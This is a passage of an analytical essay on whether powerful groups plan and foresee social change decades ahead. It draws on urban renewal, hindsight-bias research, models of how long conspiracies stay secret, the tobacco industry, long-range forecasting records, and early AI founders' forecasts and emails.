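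The minutes are strong evidence against Dahl's picture of reluctant businessmen. They don't establish that businessmen ruled, and Domhoff concedes that they don't prove the Chamber caused the programme. Dahl's test of power requires disagreement, and Lee and the Chamber wanted the same thing, so we can't tell from the project which of them had more power. It shows only that both got their way over residents who would have preferred to stay. The business side was also divided. Yale lost the Oak Street housing site to a local businessman and his out-of-town partners, who complained to federal officials that the bidding was rigged.

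The outcome matters more for the question of long plans. The Chamber and Yale got their cleared land and a state-funded highway. They had wanted to save the downtown, but state highway officials doubted the road would do that, because the city was already moving towards its northern and north-eastern suburbs. New Haven's population fell from about 160,000 in 1960 to 123,600 in 2000. In 2014, the city was seeking a state subsidy to remove the highway.

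### Short horizons

Most leaders hold their positions for less than ten years. Members of the US House of Representatives face an election every two years. The median chief executive in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had been in the job for just under five years in 2022, according to the research firm Equilar.

For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another twenty at length. They asked what the executives would do if their company were about to miss its quarterly earnings target. Eighty per cent said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and more than half said they would delay a new project even if the delay cost the company some value. In answer to a separate question, 78 per cent said they would give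 up economic value to keep earnings smooth from one quarter to the next.

The survey asked about hypothetical choices, and most of the executives who would sacrifice value for smoother earnings would sacrifice only a little. The economist Steven Kaplan objected in 2018 that critics had accused American companies of short-termism for decades. If they were right, he argued, profits should have collapsed by now, but they were near record levels. The survey and Kaplan can both be right, because a company can trim its research budget every March and still spend fifteen years developing a drug. The survey makes it doubtful that ordinary listed companies will stick to a costly plan whose benefits nobody can see yet. It is weaker evidence about family firms, foundations and founders with a majority of the votes, who don't have to satisfy stock market investors each quarter.

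Voters can be as impatient as shareholders. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) compared American presidential election results with government disaster spending and found that voters rewarded relief after a disaster but not preparation before one. They estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about fifteen dollars in later damage.

Governments nevertheless sometimes impose costs now for benefits decades later. Alan Jacobs, in *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), compared pension decisions in Germany, Britain, the United States and Canada over more than a century. He concluded that politicians do this when they feel reasonably safe from punishment at the next election, believe that the policy will deliver its benefits, and have the institutional power to overcome organised groups that would rather not pay. In Canada, government actuaries warned that the pension fund would run out by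 2015. In 1997, the federal government and most provinces agreed to raise contributions from under 6 per cent of covered earnings to 9.9 per cent by 2003, and to invest the surplus. The fund held more than C$700 billion in 2025.

Actuaries know roughly how many people will turn 65 in thirty years, which makes pensions easier to plan in one respect, but few other social changes are so predictable.

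### Which long plans remain plausible

One united group is therefore very unlikely to carry out a detailed plan for a whole society over decades. It would have to predict how millions of people would respond, and it would need rivals to keep agreeing and successors to keep funding the plan.

Plans with a single, limited aim are more likely to work, especially when the planners can change their methods as they go. They work best in an organisation that outlives its founders, has its own money and rewards people along the way. A law student who joined the Federalist Society in 1982, for example, made useful contacts at once and did not have to wait for a Supreme Court majority to benefit. Preventing change takes even less foresight, as US Steel showed in Gary.

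Planners can achieve a limited aim without controlling what follows from it. Otto von Bismarck introduced old-age pensions in Germany in 1889, partly to win workers away from socialism, but the Social Democrats became the largest party in the Reichstag in 1912. Germany still has the pension system, although war and inflation had wiped out its reserves by the end of 1923.

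## How outsiders can tell a long-term plan from hindsight

A patient group with one limited aim can sometimes carry out a plan over decades, so a claim that somebody planned an outcome should be considered. But people usually make such claims after they know what happened and who benefited, and knowing either one makes a plan look more likely than the evidence warrants.

### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once an event has happened, that it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in his 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted in 2003). He gave students in Israel a 150-word description of an event they were unlikely to know about, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a final sentence that gave each group a different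 outcome: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Everyone then estimated how likely each of the four outcomes had been.

Students who had read no ending gave the British a 34 per cent chance of victory on average, while those who had read that the British won gave them 57 per cent. This was the largest gap in 24 comparisons across four such events. In every comparison, students who had read that an ending happened rated it as likelier than those who had read no ending, by an average of 10.8 percentage points, although most of the endings were false.

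The endings also changed which facts seemed important. The description said that British officers learned caution only after sharp setbacks. Students who thought the British had won rated the importance of this fact at 5.8 out of 7, and those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. People looking for the origin of a plan are prone to the same error. Lewis Powell's 1971 memorandum looks momentous because conservatives later won a majority on the Supreme Court, and few people reread the memoranda of movements that failed.

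In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they didn't know the ending, and the gap hardly shrank. In another study, he and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict what would happen on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Months later, the same people remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. Someone who says he saw an event coming may therefore sincerely misremember what he predicted.

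Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) found a clear effect among 890 participants. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians. The other failure has a very similar design and a nearly identical summary, so the two may share a sample. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff points to evidence of the bias in many other settings. He adds that warning people about it has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct what they knew at the time might reduce it. For claims about elites, this means reading what people wrote before the outcome.

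### Who benefits?

Almost every large change makes somebody richer or more powerful, whether or not anyone planned it. When the high street in the supermarket town emptied, the supermarket gained, but so did online retailers and whoever bought the empty shops cheaply.

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, can show how little this tells us. Suppose an outsider starts with a 10 per cent estimate that a powerful group planned some outcome. If a group did plan it, there is a 99 per cent chance that the outsider will find a powerful group that gained. If nobody planned it, the chance is still 95 per cent. After finding such a group, the outsider should raise the estimate to:

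(0.10 × 0.99) / (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 10.4 per cent

The outsider might next look for a memorandum, written before the event, that sets out the goal and the steps towards it. Perhaps such a document would turn up in 30 per cent of planned cases, and in 1 per cent of unplanned ones because people also write down schemes that have no effect. Finding one would then raise the estimated probability of a plan from 10.4 to about 78 per cent. Finding none would lower it only to about 7.6 per cent, because planners often leave no document that an outsider can find.

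These numbers are invented, but the first result holds whenever those without a plan win nearly as often as those with one. A gain is better evidence of a plan if it required unusual preparation. The supermarket's profits are weak evidence, but the chain's purchase of a field six years before it applied to build is harder to explain by luck.

### How long a secret lasts

Many theories about long plans require a large number of people to keep quiet. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long they could. Suppose that N people know a secret and that each has a small chance, p, of exposing it in any year, deliberately or by accident. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as a steady rate, so the chance L that the secret has come out after t years is:

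L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

He estimated p from three scandals: the internet surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. He also used high figures for the number of people involved, such as all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency, which makes each person look better at keeping secrets. His lowest estimate of p was about 4 in a million.

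With that figure, a secret has about a 1 per cent chance of coming out within 25 years if 100 people know it, 10 per cent if 1,000 do and 63 per cent if 10,000 do. If the moon landing had been faked and all 411,000 people working for NASA in 1965 had known, the secret would almost certainly have come out within four years.

Grimes made an error in modelling conspiracies whose members die or leave. Some of his curves showed the chance that the secret had already leaked decreasing over time, which is impossible. A reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed this out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* three days after publication. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced the formula for those cases with one that adds up the changing risk year by year. The formula for a constant number of people was right, and so are the figures above.

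The estimate of p is a bigger problem, because it comes only from secrets that came out. Grimes admits that this may make p too high, but thinks his other generous assumptions outweigh it. He may be right, but three cases are too few to tell, especially since the FBI case gives a p about 60 times higher than the other two. With the FBI value, a secret among 100 people has a 45 per cent chance of coming out in 25 years, rather than 1 per cent.

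The formula also assumes that people leak independently, but one person's disclosure can encourage others, and a shared fear of prosecution can silence a whole office. A leak may also achieve nothing. Frederic Whitehurst, an FBI scientist, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about the bureau's forensic methods between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him.

The model is most useful against theories in which tens of thousands of people would have to lie for decades. It does little to rule out plots by small groups, which is one reason some people worry about AI that could replace a plotter's staff.

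### When it is reasonable to believe in a conspiracy

Popper and Pigden disagreed about whether plots usually fail, but even if they do, that would not show which particular theories to reject. Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, looked for features that would identify the unreasonable ones in advance. These theories contradict an official account, attribute bad motives to the plotters, connect events that seem unrelated, and rest on stray facts that the official account leaves out. But theories about Watergate and the Iran-Contra affair also fit this description, and both plots were real. Keeley concluded that no such list of features can identify unreasonable theories in advance.

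He also defended conspiracy theorists against the usual complaint that their theories can't be refuted. Scientists can demand theories that evidence could disprove because nature doesn't try to mislead them. But Richard Nixon tried to mislead investigators, and applying that standard strictly would have led them to drop the Watergate theory too soon.

Keeley's own test is how much distrust a theory requires as time passes. His example is the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City. According to one theory, agents of a federal bureau knew of the plot, failed to stop it and covered up their failure. At first, only a few agents had to be lying. Then the FBI investigated and reported no cover-up, so its agents had to be lying too, as did any journalists who had looked into it. Each failure to find evidence adds more people to the conspiracy and makes the theory less believable. In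 the end, a believer has to distrust nearly every institution that could supply evidence of anything. On stray facts, Keeley notes that even a true account won't fit all the available data, because some of it is wrong.

Dentith (2016), in *When inferring to a conspiracy might be the best explanation*, is more sympathetic to conspiracy theories and wants people to judge each one individually, by how likely the conspiracy was to begin with, how well the evidence supports it, and how it compares with rival explanations. Sometimes every plausible rival is a conspiracy too. The former Russian security officer Alexander Litvinenko died in London in 2006 after somebody put polonium-210, a rare radioactive substance, in his tea. Several people must have planned this in secret, so the only question was who they were. Dentith also warns that official accounts can be insincere, as some of the claims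 about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion may have been.

Keeley's and Dentith's views are compatible on most points. Dentith is right that calling something a conspiracy doesn't settle whether the claim is true, and Keeley explains why a theory that was reasonable at first may no longer be reasonable thirty years later.

### The cigarette companies

The American tobacco industry ran a conspiracy for about forty years. By 1950, British and American researchers had published large studies linking smoking to lung cancer, and in late 1953 the press reported that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice. That December, the heads of most of the big cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. In January 1954, the companies placed an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers saying they did not believe their products were harmful and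 would pay for research into the question.

Medical journals had published the evidence that smoking was dangerous, but the tobacco companies hid what their staff thought of that evidence and what they wanted from the research. In February 1953, Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the published studies and concluded that they tended to confirm the link with lung cancer. Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer at Brown & Williamson, wrote in 1963 that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. In 1972, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, described a strategy nearly twenty years old that was partly "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

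In the 1950s, outsiders could hardly have told this from honest doubt. Ronald Fisher, one of the century's greatest statisticians, argued that the same genes might make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. He was a paid consultant to British tobacco manufacturers, but his argument was serious and needed an answer.

By the mid-1960s, outsiders had better grounds for suspicion. Senator Maurine Neuberger criticized the tobacco industry's conduct in her 1963 book *Smoke Screen*. In 1964, an expert committee appointed by the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The Tobacco Institute had been able to veto candidates for the committee, yet the companies rejected its conclusion and kept calling for more research. If their doubts had been honest, they would have been more likely to accept the findings of a committee they had helped choose.

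Proof took another thirty years. In 1988, a federal judge who had seen some of the companies' internal papers held that a jury could reasonably find a conspiracy. In April 1994, seven tobacco chief executives told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Weeks later, newspapers began reporting on documents secretly copied by Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm working for Brown & Williamson. Lawsuits by American states then forced the companies to release tens of millions of pages, and in 2006 another federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that they had conspired to deceive the public for about fifty years.

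Nobody knows how many people understood the whole strategy. If 500 did, Grimes's formula gives only an 8 per cent chance that one of them would have exposed it within forty years. The formula leaves out court orders, which produced most of the evidence.

By Keeley's test, the suspicion was reasonable throughout, because holding it did not require believing that more and more people were lying. A believer in 1964 had to distrust the companies, their lobbyists and some of the scientists they paid, but could still trust medical journals, universities and the Surgeon General.

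The tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in a crisis, found a policy that worked, and kept renewing it. The papers contain no forty-year plan from that meeting. The companies only wanted to go on selling cigarettes and avoid losing lawsuits. Public doubt about the science was enough to protect them, so they didn't need perfect secrecy.

### Traces that plans leave

A real plan needs people, money and time, and these usually leave traces. The traces differ in how much they prove and when outsiders can see them.

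| Trace | Why it is evidence of a plan | When outsiders can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Dated documents that state the goal | They prove that someone had the aim before the result | At once for published programmes; often decades later for internal papers |
| Budgets | Paying for something year after year takes more commitment than wanting it | Often in advance, in company accounts and foundations' tax filings, though the stated purpose may mislead |
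| Appointments | A group may train and place people whose posts will matter only later | Usually in advance |
| Early preparation | Buying land or hiring staff makes little sense unless the buyer expects a particular future | In advance, if someone checks the public registers |
| Repeated action at a cost | A group that keeps paying after setbacks probably has more than a passing interest | In advance, but only after several repetitions |

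Internal documents are the best evidence of a long-term plan, but they are usually the last to become public. Exxon's climate projections from the 1970s and 1980s, for example, drew wide attention only in 2015. Anything outsiders can see earlier also has innocent explanations. A foundation may pay for law professors because it wants to support legal scholarship, and a company may fund research because it wants to know the answer. Several signs together are more convincing, especially if the group keeps its aim while changing its methods, as conservative donors did after their first law firms achieved little. Even then, outsiders may be able to tell that a plan exists but not whether it will work.

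Outsiders who suspect a group of following a long-term plan can guard against hindsight by writing down what they expect the group to do next, by what date, and what would change their minds. In 1964, someone who suspected the cigarette companies could have predicted that they would respond to the next official report by calling for more research. The companies did so repeatedly over the next three decades.

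## How far ahead social consequences have been foreseen

The best evidence of long-range foresight comes from forecasts that one person recorded and another later scored, since nobody can improve a written forecast after the event. Few such records exist, partly because a researcher who collects 25-year forecasts has to wait most of a career to score them.

### Political forecasts over 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from political experts in the 1980s. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and most of their forecasts were for one to five years ahead. The experts did little better in their own fields than outside them. On changes of leader, government policy and the economy, they had trouble beating the simple assumption that things will happen about as often as they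 did in the past. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many.

The book had almost no data on forecasts of more than five years, so it did not show that nobody can see further ahead than that, as readers often concluded. Nor did it show that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, another common reading. Tetlock had asked a few dozen people for longer forecasts, and those that looked up to 25 years ahead had all reached their end dates by 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored them in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*.

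In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated how likely each of about twenty countries was to declare itself a nuclear power, and prove it with a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters did the same and also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. Fifteen of the forecasters had worked on nuclear weapons professionally, and nine had written about secession, civil war or border disputes.

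The researchers used the Brier score, which squares the gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Someone who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The researchers compared the forecasters with two simple rules, one that always predicts no change and one that gives every case the average rate of change over the period, which no forecaster could have known in advance.

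| Forecasts over 25 years | Nuclear weapons | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Predict no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Predict the average rate | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Non-specialists | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.05 | 0.15 |

On average, the nuclear specialists gave a 72 per cent chance to the changes that took place within 25 years and 9 per cent to those that didn't, compared with 52 and 13 per cent for the other forecasters. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. A companion analysis, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, found that the specialists' advantage was larger for longer-range forecasts.

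Expertise made no difference in forecasting border changes. Nine of the 40 possible changes happened, including South Sudan's secession and Russia's seizure of Ukrainian territory. Specialists had given those nine an average chance of 37 per cent, and non-specialists had given them 41 per cent. Expertise probably helped more with nuclear weapons because a bomb takes years of work at reactors and enrichment plants, which specialists can watch, while a border can move after a few weeks of fighting.

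The results come from few forecasters and few events. India, Pakistan and North Korea account for all the nuclear changes, partly because Tetlock deliberately picked things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a chance. The forecasters spent only about a minute on each country, so more time might have improved their answers. Their forecasts can also be tested against only one course of history. In 1997, the nuclear specialists put the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years at 11 per cent, and the others put it at 18 per cent. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better, but Tetlock and colleagues calculate that a single nuclear war would have reversed the ranking.

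### Forecasts of technology

Studies disagree widely about how accurate technology forecasts are, mostly because the studies count success differently. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the military equipment of 2020. The sources included a think-tank report, a news magazine article and a thriller by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored each forecast from 0 (entirely wrong) to 1 (entirely right), and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, communications and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

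Kott and Perconti marked the forecasts generously. They counted a forecast as true if a working example was on sale or in experimental use in any developed country. Where an author had written that something might exist if research went well, Kott and Perconti changed this to a statement that it would exist. They also scored the forecasts two years early and ignored inventions that nobody had predicted, so an author lost no marks for missing even the most important weapon of the period. They call this last gap the most serious one.

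They also describe a much harsher study from 2013 by Fye and colleagues, which found that only 14 per cent of forecasts looking 11 or more years ahead succeeded. A forecast counted as a success only if the event happened close to the predicted year, within 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and that year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2010 had to come true between 2004 and 2016. The 14 per cent matters more to a planner who needs to know when to build a factory, while the 0.76 is somewhat reassuring for one who only wants to know which research is worth funding.

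Computing seems easier to forecast than other technology. In a 2002 study, Richard Albright checked forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 and judged about 80 per cent of those on computers and communications correct, but fewer than half of the rest. He attributed the difference to a trend that forecasters could extend, since computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967.

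The forecasts in these studies are about whether a device will exist, which is much easier to predict than what people will do with it. One of the 81 military forecasts was that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many targets on the ground. A forecaster could get this right without any idea of which countries would buy the drones or whether wars would become more common.

Forecasts about society are often too vague to score. Luke Muehlhauser looked for a usable record on behalf of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) reports that he found little he could learn from. Some old forecasts were precise, such as one from 1980 that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. (It had about 6.1 billion.) But a forecast from 1964 said that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and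 one from 1983 said that large corporate farms with absentee owners would not account for a "significant number" of farms by then. Scoring these would require first deciding what counts as "high-IQ" or "significant".

Even the precise forecasts seldom came with probabilities, so readers often can't tell a confident prediction from a guess. Most also lacked a simple rule to compare them with, like the ones Tetlock used. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of long-range forecasts and found it hard to learn from too. He also noticed that the people who ran even the best-known exercises had apparently never gone back to check them. This weakens both the claim that elites foresee the distant future and the claim that they can't, because both sides usually argue from a few famous examples.

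### What Exxon's scientists expected

The best-documented case of a powerful organisation foreseeing harm decades ahead is Exxon. In 2015, journalists published internal documents showing that its scientists had been warning executives about global warming since the late 1970s. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examined how accurate those scientists had been, using 16 temperature projections from 1977 to 2003 found in 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications. Exxon's scientists had modelled 12 of these projections, usually with academic colleagues, and had taken the other four from outside research.

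The researchers compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019 in most cases. They counted it as accurate if the difference between projected and observed warming was within the margin of error. Ten of the 16 passed. In a second test, they compared the warming for a given increase in greenhouse gases, to allow for people burning more or less fuel than the scientists had assumed. Twelve passed. Between 63 and 83 per cent of the projections were accurate, depending on the test and on whether several scenarios in one graph count separately. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade.

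Each projection also received a skill score, which compares its errors with those of a forecast of no warming. A perfect projection scores 100 per cent, and one no better than the no-warming forecast scores zero. Exxon's own models averaged 72 per cent. The projections that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent. The worst of the Exxon documents was the earliest, from 1977, which predicted too much warming.

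Two of the three researchers have given expert help in lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to sell oil company shares, so their work needs careful checking. But they used established methods for testing climate models, and anyone can compare the old graphs with the temperature record. Their findings about Exxon's public statements depend more on the choice of quotations, but are also hard to dismiss. A 1982 internal briefing that circulated widely among managers contained a projection that later scored 82 per cent. In 2000, chief executive Lee Raymond wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough "to make reasonable predictions".

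Exxon had hired good climate scientists, but its foresight was no better than that of outsiders. Its projections matched those of university and government scientists, and five of the 12 documents that contained them were articles in scientific publications. The documents don't show that anyone at Exxon wanted the planet to warm. Its managers could foresee a harm without aiming at it, like the directors who read the consultant's memo about the high street.

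The scientists could see so far ahead because warming follows from a physical process that they understood. Carbon dioxide traps heat, and a simple formula gives the extra heating F, in watts per square metre, when its concentration rises from C₀ to C:

F = 5.35 × ln(C / C₀)

Doubling the concentration therefore adds about 3.7 watts per square metre, regardless of who governs or what people believe about the climate. The gas stays in the air for a long time and the oceans warm slowly, so temperatures don't swing from decade to decade as oil prices do. Even the human part of the forecast was fairly steady, because power stations and car factories last for decades. Later models, with the same physics and much more detail, have held up too. *How well have CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6 future climate projections portrayed the recently observed warming* (Carvalho, Rafael and colleagues, 2022) found that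 three generations of models had projected slightly less warming than occurred.

People's response to the problem was much harder to predict. For much of the 2000s and 2010s, the International Energy Agency, which advises mostly wealthy governments, forecast that the growth of solar power would soon level off. Its forecasts were repeatedly too low because subsidies in Germany and factories in China made the panels cheaper, and more people bought them.

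### When people respond: Facebook

In a letter to investors in February 2012, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people who shared more would understand each other better, and that Facebook's tools could bring "a more honest and transparent dialogue around government". He was selling shares at the time, so the letter may not contain everything he expected. But he seems to have believed much of it. In November 2016, days after Donald Trump's election, he called it "a pretty crazy idea" that false news on Facebook had influenced the result.

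He withdrew that remark the next year. In April 2018, he told Congress that Facebook had done too little to stop people using its tools for harm, including false news, foreign interference in elections and hate speech. "We didn't take a broad enough view of our responsibility," he said. That November, the company accepted that it had not done enough to prevent people from using Facebook to incite violence in Myanmar, where the army had driven more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, out of the country.

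Facebook's engineers understood their site far better than climate scientists understand the atmosphere, but they couldn't predict its effect on politics because users kept adapting their behaviour to it. In January 2018, the company began to favour posts that prompted conversation, hoping that people would spend less time scrolling passively and more time interacting with friends. Politicians noticed that angry posts got more comments. According to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* published in 2021, one Polish party told Facebook that the change had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from about half to 80 per cent.

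Some people did foresee harm from Facebook. Researchers and activists warned the company about hate speech in Myanmar for several years before the worst violence. In June 2016, Andrew Bosworth, a senior executive, wrote in an internal memo that somebody might die in a terrorist attack coordinated on the company's tools. He later said that he wrote the memo to provoke debate and never agreed with it. But these warnings came about a decade after Facebook started, when it already had more than a billion users.

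### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology early on, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms have invested in it, other products depend on it, and users have arranged their lives around it, so change is slow and expensive. In the 1900s, for example, a British royal commission on the motor car thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads. Collingridge argued that nobody could then have predicted the car's later effects confidently enough to justify controls. People who want governments to restrain AI soon often argue, as he did, that a technology becomes harder to change once it is widely used.

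*Social Control of Technological Risks* says a new technology's effects are hard to know early because the technology is still changing and many of its effects appear only once people use it widely. Better forecasting can't entirely solve this, since some of what the forecaster needs to know has not happened yet.

Exxon's scientists warned of global warming decades before its worst harm, but far too late to change the technology cheaply, because by 1977 the world already got about nine tenths of its commercial energy from coal, oil and gas. Late control can still work despite the dilemma. Refrigerators and spray cans all over the world used chlorofluorocarbons when chemists warned in 1974 that these gases could damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production and later to end it. It helped that a few companies made most of the gases and could sell substitutes.

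Collingridge doubted that forecasting would ever be good enough, so he proposed making decisions that are easy to correct. People can discover a mistake in such a decision quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and they can undo it at low cost. This approach favours small units over large ones, short construction times, and keeping several alternatives in use. He thought nuclear power did badly by this standard. A reactor takes years to build and costs so much that its owners can hardly afford to abandon it, and they may have ordered several more before they discover a fault in the first.

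Following his advice costs money, because large plants are often cheaper to run than small ones and alternatives have to be maintained. What counts as reversible is also less clear than it looks. Facebook could change how it ranked posts in an afternoon, which made it unusually easy to correct. But the company could not undo what had happened in Myanmar, and users who disliked the site could not easily leave while all their friends stayed.

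In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) complain that writers on innovation constantly cite Collingridge's dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of his work. They use his work to ask how innovators can be made to answer to the public. This matters because the people who could correct a technology may profit from leaving it alone. Users and neighbours usually notice the harm first but have little say.

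Supporters of anticipatory governance think Collingridge gave up on foresight too easily. The political scientist David Guston, who developed the approach at Arizona State University, agrees that nobody can predict a new technology's effects. He argues that people can still prepare by imagining several plausible futures, asking the public about them, and putting social scientists in laboratories while engineers are still making choices. Erik Fisher took this last approach at an engineering laboratory in Colorado, where he regularly questioned researchers about their decisions. He reported that they changed some of their methods and safety practices as a result.

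Responsible innovation, a related approach, adds that somebody must be willing to change course. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten set it out in 2013, using a British experiment as their main example. The project team wanted to spray water from a hose attached to a balloon a kilometre up, to test equipment that might one day cool the planet by spreading particles much higher in the atmosphere. The water was harmless, but the research council that funded the project made the team first consider what the technology might lead to and find out what the public thought. The council delayed the flight in 2011, and the project's leader cancelled it the next year, citing the lack of rules for such experiments and a patent application by people connected with the project.

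Owen and Macnaghten had helped with the review, so they were not neutral judges of its success. It is also hard to know whether imagining futures makes anyone better at foreseeing them, because a scenario that claims only to be plausible is even harder to score than the vague forecasts Muehlhauser found. The balloon case shows that people can stop a technology before they know what it will do, but this one was easy to stop because the researchers depended on public money and no competitor was about to launch a balloon.

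## What the builders of today's AI planned and foresaw

Some of the people who built today's AI companies wrote down what they expected years in advance, and a lawsuit has made many of their private emails public decades earlier than usual. These records are better evidence of a plan than later interviews, which are subject to hindsight bias. For example, Demis Hassabis has said that he and his partners thought of DeepMind as a twenty-year project when they started it in London in 2010, which may be true, but he said it after the company had succeeded.

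### Shane Legg's dates

Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, left a firmer record. On 31 December 2011, he wrote on his blog that he was again keeping his forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) unchanged. AGI is a machine that handles about as wide a range of mental tasks as a person. His probability curve peaked in 2025 and had a mean of 2028, which implies an even chance of AGI by about 2027. He also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, a single system that had mostly learnt basic sight, hearing, movement and language.

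The proto-AGI came late. By the end of 2019, separate programs could do each of these things, but a single network that could caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm, DeepMind's Gato, appeared only in 2022. It did not process sound. The main forecast is not yet due, and Legg has hardly moved it. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, minimal AGI would handle the mental tasks that most people typically perform, and he now expects full AGI three to six years after it. Minimal AGI may be an easier target than the "human level" of his 2011 forecast, so he may have kept the date partly by changing what it refers to.

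Legg had reached his date largely by extending the growth of computing power, the same kind of steady trend that helped the forecasters of 1967. His forecast gave the founders a rough date for AGI, but they still needed a way to pay for it. They sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, partly for the money and computers their research needed.

### The founding of OpenAI

Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, worried about Google's ownership of DeepMind. Their emails appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which combines court documents with messages that OpenAI published. Both sides in the lawsuit chose what helped their case, and some passages are redacted, so the archive may leave out important plans.

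On 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first. A month later, he proposed that a foundation own the technology and that five people decide how to use it for the good of the world when the right use wasn't obvious. The five were Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires. Musk agreed to everything. This is one of the clearest written cases of a few rich men proposing to decide a technology's future, but the five never formed such a board.

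OpenAI's founders do seem to have carried out one long-term plan, which was to become less open. In December 2015, OpenAI promised to spread its technology widely. Weeks later Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, wrote to the other founders that it should become less open as it came closer to building AI, and that sharing all its research was the right strategy for now because it helped recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". In 2023, OpenAI withheld most details of how it had made GPT-4, citing competition as well as safety. The plan was not entirely secret, since in March 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, drafted an answer for *Wired* saying that giving research away might not be best in the longer term.

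### The bet on size

Frontier AI now depends on enormous amounts of computing, but not all of OpenAI's founders expected this at the start. In February 2016, Sutskever told Musk that the field lacked key ideas, and that large clusters of computers were worth having but less important than talented people.

By 12 July 2017, he had changed his mind. He now suspected that slow computers might explain all past failures to build AGI, and he expected the hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years. He thought researchers would then find the right methods by experiment, and that AGI could come in as little as six to eight years, between 2023 and 2025.

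His shorter forecasts are easier to check. He wrote that within three years robotics should be "completely solved", AI should prove a long-standing mathematical conjecture and consistently win programming competitions, and there should be convincing chatbots. The chatbots arrived roughly on time, with OpenAI's GPT-3 in June 2020. AI systems began to win programming contests and settle open mathematical questions only around 2025, and robotics is still unsolved. He also promised a complete solution to "adversarial examples", tiny changes to an image that make a program misread it, by the end of August, but researchers still don't have one.

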